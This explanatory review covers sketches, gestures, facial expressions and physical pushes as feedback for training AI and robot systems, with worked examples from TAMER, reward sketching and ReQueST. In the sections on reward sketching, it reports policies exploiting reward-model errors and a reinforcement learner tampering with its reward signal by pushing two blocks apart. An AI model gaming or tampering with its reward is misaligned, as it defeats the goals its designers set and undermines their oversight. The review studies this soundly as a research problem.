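# Sketches, images and gestures as human feedback to AI systems

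## What non-text feedback is and what it is meant to convey

Non-text feedback is any signal other than written or spoken words that a person uses to show an AI system what they want or how well it is doing. It may be a push on a robot arm, a pointing finger, a line on a photograph, a curve drawn under a video, a click on one of two pictures, or a frown. Some systems train on these signals, which changes their later behavior, while others treat them as instructions for a single task.

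In a household example that recurs in the robotics literature, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it, and the owner does not want the cup to pass over the laptop. She could say so, but she could also draw a line around the laptop on a camera image of the table, point at the laptop and shake her head, or push the arm onto a wider path. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to show that a single movement can have several explanations. If she guides the arm once around the laptop, a learning algorithm can explain the path equally well by a wish to keep the cup upright or by a general preference for curved paths.

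### How a signal becomes training data

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a system passes through, which here includes every position of the arm from picking up the cup to setting it down. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. A robot can copy a policy directly from demonstrations, but as Bobu and colleagues point out, a copied policy contains only which action went with which situation, without the reason the action was good, so it fails in situations unlike the training ones.

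Much of the research therefore aims at a reward function, a rule that scores how good each state or behaviour is. The robot looks for the trajectory with the highest total score. The algorithm cannot observe the owner's own reward function, so it uses a reward model, an estimate learned from her feedback. The robot can then apply what it has learned to new situations. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) gives the example of a robot that moves closer to a second table after a person has pushed it closer to the first.

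In learning from human preferences, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. Training adjusts a reward model until the chosen clips score higher than the rejected ones. This usually assumes that the chance of picking a clip depends on the gap between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model). The system then adjusts its policy to get higher scores from the reward model. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reports that these pairwise comparisons have become so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only this kind of feedback.

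A little arithmetic shows where the trouble with the push comes from. In its simplest form the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable aspects of the scene:

r(s) = w₁ × (distance from the laptop) + w₂ × (distance from the table edge) + …

The reward of a trajectory is the sum of this over all its states, and learning the reward means finding the weights. Suppose the owner's push takes the cup 20 cm further from the laptop and, because of where the laptop is, 10 cm further from the table edge. The new path has a higher reward than the old one under the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), so the robot cannot tell from the push which of them is right. If she later moves the laptop to the middle of the table, a robot with the weights (1, 0) will steer around it, but one with the weights (0, 1) will carry the coffee over it.

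In real scenes, a correction can have many more than two possible explanations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists eight for an arm carrying a coffee cup, among them the tilt of the cup, its height above the table and the distances to a person, a bowl and a fork. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, add that dragging the arm also lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose letting the person correct the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while she moves the laptop until the motion is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the edit. They tested this with a harmless cup placed next to the laptop. None of the four models they compared learned from pushes on the arm that the laptop was what mattered; all of them marked the area where both objects had first stood. When trained on edits to the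 scene, one model learned something close to the correct pattern, two marked far too wide an area, and the fourth never learned that the laptop mattered. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves, so the experiment is evidence about how much information an edit contains, not about whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

### Instruction, preference and value

If the algorithm has correctly inferred that the push was about the laptop, the question remains what sort of wish the push expressed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things people may mean by aligning an AI system with a person. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024), a large literature review, adopts Gabriel's list. The middle column below paraphrases his definitions, and the right-hand column applies them to the cup.

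| Goal of alignment | The system does… | The push on the arm, read this way |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Move left, now |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | Deliver the coffee without passing over the laptop |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Of the possible paths, take one further from the laptop |
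| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Keep even further away, because the cup is fuller than she thinks |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | Keep her from losing her work, whether or not she pushed |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Take care with other people's belongings, here and elsewhere |

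Three of these matter most for wordless signals. An instruction concerns what to do now, and a preference concerns which of several outcomes a person would choose. A value is what a person holds to be important or right across situations. This is close to the definition that Shen and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which a value is a belief about desirable ends or conduct that goes beyond specific situations and guides how people choose and judge. Gabriel's definition is more demanding, since it concerns what the system ought to do. But he grants that in practice AI would have to follow people's beliefs about value, and a push could be evidence only of those beliefs.

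When an owner pushes a robot away from a laptop as it carries coffee, the push can be read as an instruction, a preference or a value. The robot moves the same way now under all three readings, but they imply different behaviour later. As an instruction, the push stops applying once the cup is on the table; the owner may only have been reaching for a pen. As a preference, it applies the next time the robot carries coffee past the laptop. As a value, it also applies to a library book or a guest's phone, and gives no reason for a detour when the cup is empty. The force and direction of the push are the same in all three cases, so a system needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as further corrections in different scenes or the answer to a question. If the robot applies the correction at a second table, this does not show that the owner meant it generally, because the algorithm did the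 generalising.

Ngui and colleagues went one step in this direction with a rule to avoid the laptop only when the cup is open. They supplied traces for the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces for the closed one. Two of their models, which represent the scene as a network of objects with attributes, came close to zero error on the closed cup. An older method that ignores attributes learned the same avoidance for both cups. A rule about open cups is closer to the owner's reason than a rule about where the laptop was, but it still expresses a preference about cups and laptops.

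Even a correctly inferred preference may be a poor guide to a value. Gabriel's first difficulty is a technical one called degeneracy, which means that many reward functions fit any observed behaviour, as with the weights above. An observer also learns little from behaviour about situations that people seldom meet, such as emergencies. Gabriel's other objections are moral. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, or wish others ill, and they adapt what they want to what they expect to get. After a year with a clumsy robot, an owner may have given up pushing it, and her inaction would look like satisfaction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the point to everyday software, where a click on a link need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect their values.

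*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses "preference" to name a type of signal, which is easily confused with the word's ordinary sense. A person gives a demonstration by guiding a robot arm through the whole task, a correction by pushing or twisting the arm to fix part of the motion, and a preference by watching and ranking the robot's performance. But a demonstration can also reveal a preference in the ordinary sense, and a ranking can rest on a moral conviction.

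### Deliberate signals, reactions, and images

Explicit feedback is a signal the person gives on purpose to direct or judge the system. Implicit feedback is a reaction the person shows without meaning to instruct it, such as a wince. The literature draws this line inconsistently, as its treatment of gestures shows. Shen and colleagues list sketches, images and gestures as explicit feedback, while Metz and colleagues list gestures, and even natural language, as implicit. Metz and colleagues also describe explicit feedback as deliberate, but their formal definition depends on how the signal is processed. A button press is explicit because software can use the number directly, while a gesture is implicit because a statistical model must first convert it into a number. They classify purpose separately, by whether the person is evaluating, instructing, describing, or intending nothing.

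Classifying signals by their purpose is more useful for understanding how they can be misread. A person who points at the laptop expects the robot to act on it and will probably try again if it does not. A wince may be a reaction to an email, and the person may not know they are on camera.

Human feedback can be about images or given by means of them. In feedback about images, a person rates a generated picture or picks the better of two, and the same kind of rating could apply to a paragraph. In feedback by means of images, a person uses a picture to communicate, for example by circling the laptop in a photograph, drawing the path a cup should take, or showing a photograph of a well-laid table. Some feedback does both, such as a mark on a badly drawn hand in a generated portrait. Feedback about images is also relevant to perceptual alignment, the match between what a model and a person perceive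 in an image.

### What reviews of the research found

Shen and colleagues searched the literature on human–AI alignment from January 2019 to January 2024. They started with 34,213 publications and kept 411, which a team of 13 researchers coded. They found that work in machine learning and language processing relied mainly on text and on numerical signals, such as ratings and rankings, while work in human–computer interaction used a wider range of graphical and multimodal signals, including sketches and location information.

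The split also matched the stage at which feedback was collected. Machine-learning researchers collected ratings and rankings during model development and used them as training data. The more varied signals appeared mostly once a model was in use, and researchers in human–computer interaction analysed them to understand how people behave. So a sketch tended to work as an instruction for one result, while a rating changed the model for everyone. Explicit feedback dominated overall, and Shen and colleagues call implicit feedback under-explored. Their review concentrates on language models, so its machine-learning examples lean towards text; a review centred on robots would have included more pushes and demonstrations.

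The survey by Metz and colleagues, revised in February 2025, covers 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and classifies feedback along nine dimensions instead of in a single list of types. Besides purpose and form, these include whether the person gives feedback unprompted or in answer to a query, whether it concerns one moment or a whole episode, and how many alternatives the person could choose from. Someone giving a thumbs-up evaluates the system by choosing one of two options, while someone pushing a robot's arm instructs it by choosing one of infinitely many possible pushes. The number of alternatives matters because one mathematical account treats every signal as a choice from a set. Metz and colleagues also want systems to record the circumstances of a signal, such as how tired the person was or what the screen showed.

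More recent work suggests that richer feedback is often simplified before it is used in training. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback, three for simulated agents and three for language models. One displays states of the environment as points on a map. The user draws a lasso around clusters of points and ranks the clusters, and the software converts the ranking into comparisons between pairs of states. All six interfaces produce pairwise preferences of some kind in the end. Shi calls the selection preliminary and argues for interfaces that would also accept corrections, demonstrations and descriptions.

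*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, sorts feedback into orderings, scores and language, with no category for drawings or gestures. It briefly discusses images as outputs that people rank, and notes how hard it is to attach a judgement to part of a picture.

### Why wordless signals might help, and why they might not

Some wishes are hard to put into words. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" doesn't specify how far, but a person can show the distance by moving the robot's arm. A curve is quicker to draw than to describe. Pushing a robot while it is doing the wrong thing also shows when the mistake occurs. People can often recognise a perceptual quality, such as a jerky movement or the wrong shade of green, well before they can describe it. For someone who cannot type or speak, a gesture or a glance may be the only way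 to give feedback, provided that the system does not require a steady hand or a strong push.

Bobu and colleagues note that people are unreliable when they have to put exact numbers on their preferences, so they ask for an easier input called a feature trace. The person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. The algorithm assumes that the feature being taught, here closeness to the laptop, never grows stronger along the way, and by default that every trace starts where the feature is strongest. A single trace of 50 recorded positions then yields 1,225 ordered pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2), although neighbouring positions are nearly alike and the pairs are far from independent evidence.

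However, a push is both noisy and ambiguous, and better recording would not remove the ambiguity. Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues tested their method with non-experts online, using a simulated robot arm. The participants still taught usable features, but the method's advantage over a standard one was less clear when the reward relied on features taught by these novices. Metz and colleagues observe that implicit signals require little or no conscious effort from the person, which makes them suitable for long sessions. But a statistical model must then interpret the signals, and it can be wrong. Metz and colleagues also hypothesize that people will find instructive and descriptive feedback more expressive than ratings.

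Richer feedback may not always be worth having. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses one dataset of human judgements on text and finds that either-or choices already hold most of the information needed to recover people's overall preference, and that scores and comments add only a modest amount. The analysis favours either-or choices because its target was itself a preference, and the survey acknowledges that richer feedback is needed to show where something went wrong. A drawn circle can show this if the software reads it correctly.

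Some signals take much more effort and equipment to collect than others. Physical corrections require a robot that a person can safely push, or a convincing substitute. Ngui and colleagues collect theirs in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a virtual laptop without risk of damage. Drawing a line on a camera image is much easier, but the line still needs grounding, the step that maps a human signal to the behaviours it stands for. A line beside a laptop could be a barrier, a path to follow, or a careless outline of the laptop itself.

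## Gestures and faces as commands and rewards, 1980 to 2020

One early approach to grounding was to have the user speak and point at the same time. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen, with a magnetic position sensor on one wrist. Moving the arm moved a small white cross on the screen. A speech recogniser with a vocabulary of at most 120 words handled the spoken part of each command, and the user could create, move, resize and delete coloured shapes.

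Pointing is a deictic gesture, one whose meaning depends on what lies in its direction. An outstretched arm always points at something, so a computer also has to detect when the user means to point. Bolt used speech to mark that moment. If the user said "Create a blue square there", the software read the position of the cross at the word "there" and put the square on that spot, however long the user had paused before saying it. In "Put that there", it read the position twice, once for the object and once for the destination.

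Gestures let users specify things that were awkward to say. A user could move a shape without knowing its name, and could choose an empty spot with no landmark nearby. If the user used only words, such as "to the right of the green square", the programmer had already decided how far to the right the shape would go.

But pointing gave the system only a position. The action and colour came from speech, and the size defaulted to medium unless the user named one. The method also depended on a very simple world, in which each shape could be identified by its position. On a real table, a finger aimed at a laptop could mean the lid, a sticker on it or the table underneath. In another account of the project, also titled *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen add that the system could ask the user aloud about ambiguous input. Every command was an instruction in the sense used above. The system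 could store a new name for a shape, but it learned nothing about why the user wanted the shape moved. Bolt reported a demonstration and did not measure how often the software misinterpreted commands.

His users also had to keep to a fixed set of commands. In *Learning from Unscripted Deictic Gesture and Language for Human-Robot Interactions*, Matuszek, Bo and colleagues (2014) collected examples of people describing objects to a robot in a fairly unstructured way. They trained models of language and gesture on these examples so that the robot could work out which objects a person meant, but not what else the person might want. The robot learned part of the link between words, gestures and objects from data about how people actually refer to things, instead of relying on a programmer's rules. The gesture-following robots of 2026 take this approach much further.

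### Turning key presses into a model of approval

To give a command, a person has to know what the system should do next, but often she can only judge what it just did. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method for that case called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer watches a program play a game and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program never receives the game's score.

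It repeats these steps:

1. It describes the current situation, s, and each action it could take, a, as a list of numbers.
2. It predicts how much the trainer would approve of each action. Knox and Stone write this prediction as Ĥ(s, a).
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. If the trainer presses a key, it compares her judgement with what it had predicted and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. If she presses nothing, it leaves the model alone, since she may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

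The fourth step is difficult when the game is fast. In Tetris the program made less than one move a second, so a key press could count towards the latest move. Knox and Stone's other game was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer reacted to one action, the car had already taken others.

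TAMER therefore spreads the credit for a key press over recent actions. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that people respond between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action they are judging, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program then corrects its model as if the trainer had judged this weighted mixture of actions.

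TAMER also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the most reward over time. When a reward comes only at the end, the program has to work out which of many earlier actions led to it. A human trainer can think ahead and disapprove of a bad Tetris move long before the game is lost. TAMER therefore chooses actions only by the immediate approval its model predicts for them. The trainer also steers exploration. If she keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted approval eventually falls below that of another, and the program tries the other one.

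Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by their third game the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The closest comparable learning method that Knox and Stone found in earlier work cleared about 50 lines after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one.

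Knox and Stone had asked their trainers to aim for the highest score, so the results show how well people could teach a goal that someone else had set. They are little evidence of how well TAMER would learn a trainer's own preferences. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, which would mean that it has to play better later on to earn the same approval.

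### A camera in place of the keys

People tire of giving feedback by pressing keys. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) found that trainers' feedback increased early in a session and then fell sharply. Facial expressions take less effort, and TAMER can in principle use any signal that software can convert into a number for approval, but someone has to decide which number a smile or a frown stands for.

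In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) used a person's button presses to teach a system what that person's facial expressions meant. In their task, which came from prosthetic arms, a simulated hand had to choose the grip that the user preferred for an object and then move forward to grasp it. Pressing the button gave the system a penalty of 5 and sent the hand back to the start. A webcam tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the system learned which expressions tended to come before penalties, without being programmed to treat a smile as good.

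In the hardest test, each of the 15 rounds used a new object. The user pressed the button 137.4 times on average with the camera system and 623.6 times with a system that had only the button. The comparison favoured the camera system, because the button-only system identified each object by a number and could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. The button-only system did better when there were only two grips to choose from.

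The camera system received no information about the object or the grip, so it could not learn which grip the user liked for which object. It learned to keep changing grips until the user looked pleased, then move forward. Her expression was an instruction to go ahead with that grasp, and she had to repeat it for the next one even if her preference had not changed.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a fixed table instead. A classifier sorted the user's face into one of eight categories. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1. Their table gives no number for the other two categories, neutral and surprise. The system combined a TAMER model of human approval, H, with a second model, Q, which predicted the reward programmed into the task. It chose the action with the highest value of

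α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

Both weights began at 1, but the weight on human approval, α_h, was multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. The person therefore sped up the early learning but in the end had no influence. If she wanted something different from the programmed reward, the system would end up following the programmed reward.

Arakawa and colleagues compared algorithms using simulated people. In a maze, the simulated person approved of any move that reduced the player's distance from the goal in grid squares and disapproved of any other. Some feedback arrived a step or two late, some never came, and in some runs it stopped after 30 episodes. Adding the feedback directly to the programmed reward helped when feedback was prompt, but not when it was delayed. The combined method performed best. A later survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement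 Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), questions whether such feedback represents real people, whose judgements lean positive, depend on the learner's current behaviour, and change over time. The simulated person's rule can also mislead the learner in a maze with walls, where the right route may lead away from the goal for a while.

Arakawa and colleagues used real faces only at the end, when a person trained a small robot car to navigate a physical maze. They report that the car learned well even though the classifier reversed the sign of the feedback about 15% of the time. They showed this in a video but reported no comparison with a car that learned without faces.

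Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, checked what facial expressions meant before using them to train Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded them. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (about 0.58) and amusement (about 0.55), and negatively with sadness (about −0.41) and, less obviously, concentration (about −0.58).

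The webcam then recorded 28 viewers' reactions to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. Jaques and colleagues trained one network to predict the reaction from those numbers and a second to alter the numbers to improve the predicted reaction, without changing Sketch RNN itself. The altered cats tended to have larger, smiling faces with whiskers.

Then 79 people compared sketches made with and without the facial feedback. They preferred those made with it 2,843 times (about 62%) and those made without it 1,770 times. This is better evidence than an increase in smiles, because the viewers stated their choices directly. In a separate test of facial reactions, amusement rose and sadness fell significantly, but the changes in contentment and concentration were not significant.

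### 498 museum visitors train Mario

By far the largest of these experiments took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where Li and colleagues asked visitors to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The 561 participants were aged 6 to 72. Li and colleagues kept the data of 498 and excluded the rest for reasons such as missing parental consent, misunderstood instructions and random key presses. Families and friends trained in groups of up to four for up to 15 minutes, each person at a separate screen with a camera.

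All participants trained Mario with TAMER, using two keys. Some were told that their facial expressions would also train him, and some saw a leaderboard with the scores of the others in their group. But only the key presses trained Mario, because reading faces accurately in real time in a busy museum was too difficult.

Afterwards Li and colleagues cut a two-second clip around each key press and trained a neural network to predict from the face whether the press had been positive or negative. They used about 207,000 key presses and tested the network only on people whose data it had not been trained on. They dropped the face data of 31 participants who had covered their faces, talked or chewed gum. Random guessing was right about half the time in every group.

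| Group | People | Told to use their faces | Leaderboard | Key presses predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | No | No | 66% |
| Facial expression | 100 | Yes | No | 70% |
| Competitive | 135 | No | Yes | 73% |
| Competitive facial expression | 154 | Yes | Yes | 78% |

Li and colleagues tested whether these predictions were good enough to learn from by replaying the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the network's prediction, and training a new Mario on the result. In the first three groups, he did only a little better than with random feedback. In the last group, he reached about 10 points, against about 20 with perfect predictions of whether feedback was positive or negative. For comparison, the first author had trained Mario to about 120 points with the keys before the study, on the easiest level.

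The replay made it much easier to use faces as feedback. The network only had to interpret the trainer's face at moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so it never had to detect from the face alone when the trainer was giving feedback. The situations also came from a Mario agent that was learning from real key presses. An agent learning from faces would have made different mistakes, and the trainer would have reacted to those.

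Even with perfect predictions, the score later fell because many trainers changed what they were teaching. At first they taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points. Later many of them tried to teach him other things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earn nothing, and to do that they had to discourage the running. This was bad training as measured by the score, but it reflected the trainers' own preferences. The experiment measured points, so it could not show how well Mario had learned what they were trying to teach him.

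### Smiles with other causes

A system can recognise a smile correctly but misidentify its cause. The 15% error that Arakawa and colleagues report includes only misrecognised expressions. If a trainer laughs because the robot car has driven into a wall, the classifier detects the laugh correctly, but the car receives a reward of +1 for crashing.

Jaques and colleagues saw viewers smile at the idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces in the webcam picture. One viewer smiled broadly at a sketch that was no better than a scribble. They also cite a 2011 study by Hoque and Picard in which many people smiled when they were frustrated. Averaging over many viewers removes some of the noise from smiles unrelated to a sketch's quality, such as a viewer's smile at her own face, but it does not help when bad sketches are funnier than mediocre ones. As people saw more sketches, they also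 looked sadder and seemed to concentrate less, so the same expression could mean something different at the start and end of a session.

Asking people to teach with their faces makes the signal clearer, but it also turns their expressions into explicit feedback, much like key presses. Veeriah and colleagues relied on a single well-trained user, whom they asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions. In the museum, people who had been told to use their faces moved their mouths more than the control group did, which Li and colleagues attributed to exaggeration. A fixed table suits this kind of feedback well, because the person and the designer have agreed on what each expression means. But making expressions for the camera requires some of the effort that the camera was supposed to save. Li and colleagues gave their participants no practice time partly because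 they worried that people would tire of making faces.

The leaderboard affected people's facial expressions more than the instruction did, and it worked on people who had heard nothing about using expressions. Their livelier faces may have been natural, but they appeared during a family contest. The control group came closest to ordinary behaviour, and its key presses were the hardest to predict from faces. Even this group was watching Mario closely and judging him on purpose, unlike someone at home with a robot in the next room. The EMPATHIC project, also from 2020, studied the harder case of people who react without meaning to teach.

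## Drawing a reward curve under a video, 2019 to 2022 and after

In reward sketching, a person draws a curve under a video of a robot at work, and the height of the curve at each moment shows how well the robot is doing. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). A trainer who presses keys while a program is running always reacts a little late, so TAMER had to estimate which action she was judging. With a recording, she can stop the video at the exact moment she means.

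The interface shows the frame at the cursor's position, so the annotator can move back and forth through the video while she draws. She rates progress towards a given task, such as stacking a green block on a red one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A green band at the top of the scale is reserved for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The curve only evaluates movements that the robot has already made, unlike a path drawn on a camera image, which gives the robot directions.

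### From a curve to a reward model

Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often drew their curves at different heights. One person might rate a firm grasp on the block 0.4 and another 0.6, and a model trained to reproduce those numbers would have to fit both. They therefore trained a neural network on how the frames within an episode ranked, and on whether each frame counted as a success.

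The network takes a frame x and predicts a reward r(x) between 0 and 1. Training compares these predictions with the sketched height s(x) using two hinge losses, which are penalties that shrink to zero once a prediction is good enough. For two frames from the same episode, a worse one (a) and a better one (b), the losses are:

ranking loss = max(0, r(a) − r(b) + 0.1), if s(b) − s(a) > 0.2

success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)), if s(x) > 0.85

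success loss = max(0, r(x) − 0.7), if s(x) < 0.85

total loss = ranking loss + 10 × success loss

Suppose the annotator sketched frame a at 0.3 and frame b at 0.7. The gap of 0.4 is above 0.2, so the pair counts toward the ranking loss. If the network predicts 0.50 for a and 0.55 for b, the order is right, but the predictions are only 0.05 apart, less than the required margin of 0.1. The ranking loss is therefore 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05. Neither frame adds a success loss, because the annotator marked both as unfinished and both predictions are below 0.7.

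She sketched a third frame at 0.9, which counts as a success, so the prediction should be at least 0.9. If the network predicts 0.8, the success loss is 0.1. Multiplying it by the weight of 10 gives a penalty of 1.0, twenty times the penalty for the ranking error.

Annotators can therefore disagree about how high to draw the curve for a half-finished task, but they must agree on when the task is done. The ranking rule also ignores small differences, such as that between a clumsy grasp rated 0.4 and a careful one rated 0.5. Because the ranking loss applies only within an episode, a preference for one whole attempt over another has no effect unless it changes which frames count as successes.

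### What the robots learned, and what they exploited

Once trained, the reward model can score recordings for which nobody has drawn a curve. DeepMind had stored more than 400 hours of robot video from many tasks, some of it recorded while a script moved the arm to random places and opened and closed its gripper at random times. Annotators drew curves for 894 episodes for the task of lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth, and the reward model scored the rest. Cabi and colleagues then trained policies with batch reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from stored recordings without running the robot. A new task needed the same amount of drawing however large the archive grew.

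They tested the policies on a real arm, from ten starting positions in each condition, and an operator judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Task | Recordings used to train the policy | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | Objects never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift green object | All | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lift green object | All except random movements | 80% | 70% | 20% |
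| Lift green object | Lifting only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack green on red | All | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Stack green on red | All except random movements | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Stack green on red | Stacking only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts. Policies trained only on recordings of the task itself almost never worked, so the table is good evidence that a learned reward makes old recordings useful for new tasks. It doesn't show whether curves are better than other kinds of feedback, because Cabi and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and varied only the recordings.

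Annotators had sketched only some of the situations a robot could get into, so the first reward models gave high rewards to some undesired behaviours, and the policies learned to produce them. Cabi and colleagues called these reward errors "delusions". To correct one, an annotator watched episodes in which it occurred and sketched low rewards for the undesired behaviour. The researchers then retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. They usually repeated this two or three times for each task. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

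The repairs depended on a person recognising the bad behaviour after a policy had learned it. This is tolerable when a robot fumbles with blocks in a basket, but would be expensive if the behaviour broke something.

In a separate experiment, Cabi and colleagues had an annotator sketch reward curves while the robot was learning. The robot had to plug a USB key into a computer port using only its wrist camera. They started with 100 sketched demonstrations, and the annotator added about 65 sketches over the next eight hours. By then the policy was succeeding more than 80% of the time, averaged over three runs.

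### Sketching accidents that have not happened

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used reward sketches to teach a system about dangers without exposing it to them. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to fall off a cliff, usually many times, before it learns to stay away from the edge. The method they used, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), lets people judge falls that happen only in a learned simulation. Earlier work had tried ReQueST in simple two-dimensional environments, where a program generated the feedback.

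The task was to collect three apples in a three-dimensional game world. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the player stepped on a button. In one version, the player could fall off the edge of the arena. The other version contained two red blocks that it was not supposed to touch. Training went as follows:

1. Twenty contractors explored the world for eight hours each, 160 person-hours in total, and tried to avoid the dangers. Rahtz and colleagues used the 15,000 recordings to train a neural network that predicts the next video frames from the player's actions.
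2. This network generated 500 short clips from random actions. A contractor drew reward curves under them, which took eight hours, and the researchers trained a first reward model on the curves.
3. An optimiser searched for action sequences that the first reward model scored especially high or low, and the network turned 200 of them into clips. A contractor sketched these in two hours, and the researchers trained an improved reward model.
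4. In the game itself, the system simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again.

The third step let the contractor correct reward errors before the system ran in the game, whereas Cabi and colleagues had corrected them after running the robot. If the reward model wrongly gave a high score to some behaviour, the optimiser was likely to find that behaviour, and the contractor could then correct the score.

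The 700 sketches gave about 25,000 reward values in ten hours, or roughly 40 a minute, far below the hundreds a minute that Cabi and colleagues reported. Rahtz's contractors worked from blurry, computer-generated clips and were told to go over a curve several times until it looked right.

In the cliff version, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learner, depending on the size of the arena. All of ReQueST's falls were mistakes by contractors during exploration. When Rahtz and colleagues left the recordings of unsafe moments out of the training data and collected new sketches, the final system was about equally safe. It ate about two of the three apples on average, whereas a player moving at random ate one and fell off in about half of its games. The standard learner ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times during training even in the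 best case.

The version with red blocks tested whether agents would tamper with their rewards. The game sent the standard learner its rewards through the distance between the two blocks. The learner pushed them far apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and collected barely any apples. ReQueST instead took its rewards from the sketch-trained model, for which contractors had drawn the lowest possible value whenever the player came near a block. It was the only method that could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

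Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version on three labels, "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", instead of curves. This version barely managed to eat one apple consistently. The "good" label applied only when the player ate an apple, which happened in about 10 of the 500 random clips, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from. With a curve, any clip in which the player moved towards an apple was informative. The comparison slightly favours the curves, because the researchers added a programmed bonus for eating apples to the rewards from the sketches but not to the baselines' rewards.

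Performance levelled off at around 250 sketches, about a third of those collected. Many of the remaining errors came from the simulated video, in which apples flickered in and out of view, a problem that more sketches could not have fixed.

### Whose aim the curve carried

Cabi and colleagues describe reward sketching as a way of eliciting human preferences. Their annotators decided how much progress a grasp or a near miss was worth, but the researchers had chosen the task. The curves could therefore show only which moments an annotator thought were closer to the researchers' goal.

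Rahtz's contractors had even less say. Their instructions told them what height to draw, on a scale from −10 to 10:

- 0 if no apple was in view;
- 2.5 for a distant apple, rising through 5 and 7.5 to 10 as the player came very close;
- −10 as soon as the player got too close to the edge or a red block, with nothing between 0 and −10.

The instructions told contractors to score two nearby apples no higher than one. If the player was close to both an apple and the edge, contractors were to draw −10, because safety mattered more than apples. The people who wrote the instructions set this priority, which was the closest thing to a value that the curves expressed. A contractor who would have risked the edge for an apple could not express that preference.

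The contractors' own contribution was to see how far away an apple was, which is hard to program a computer to work out from raw pixels. Rahtz and colleagues trained their reward model to reproduce the heights of the curves, not only their order, so consistency mattered more than it had for Cabi and colleagues. They trained a small model to find the sketches that fitted the others worst, and corrected those that contained errors. This is sensible quality control for measuring distance, but it would be risky for learning what people want, because a curve from someone with an unusual preference would also fit badly. The museum visitors who tried to teach Mario to collect mushrooms, for example, would have stood out in the same way.

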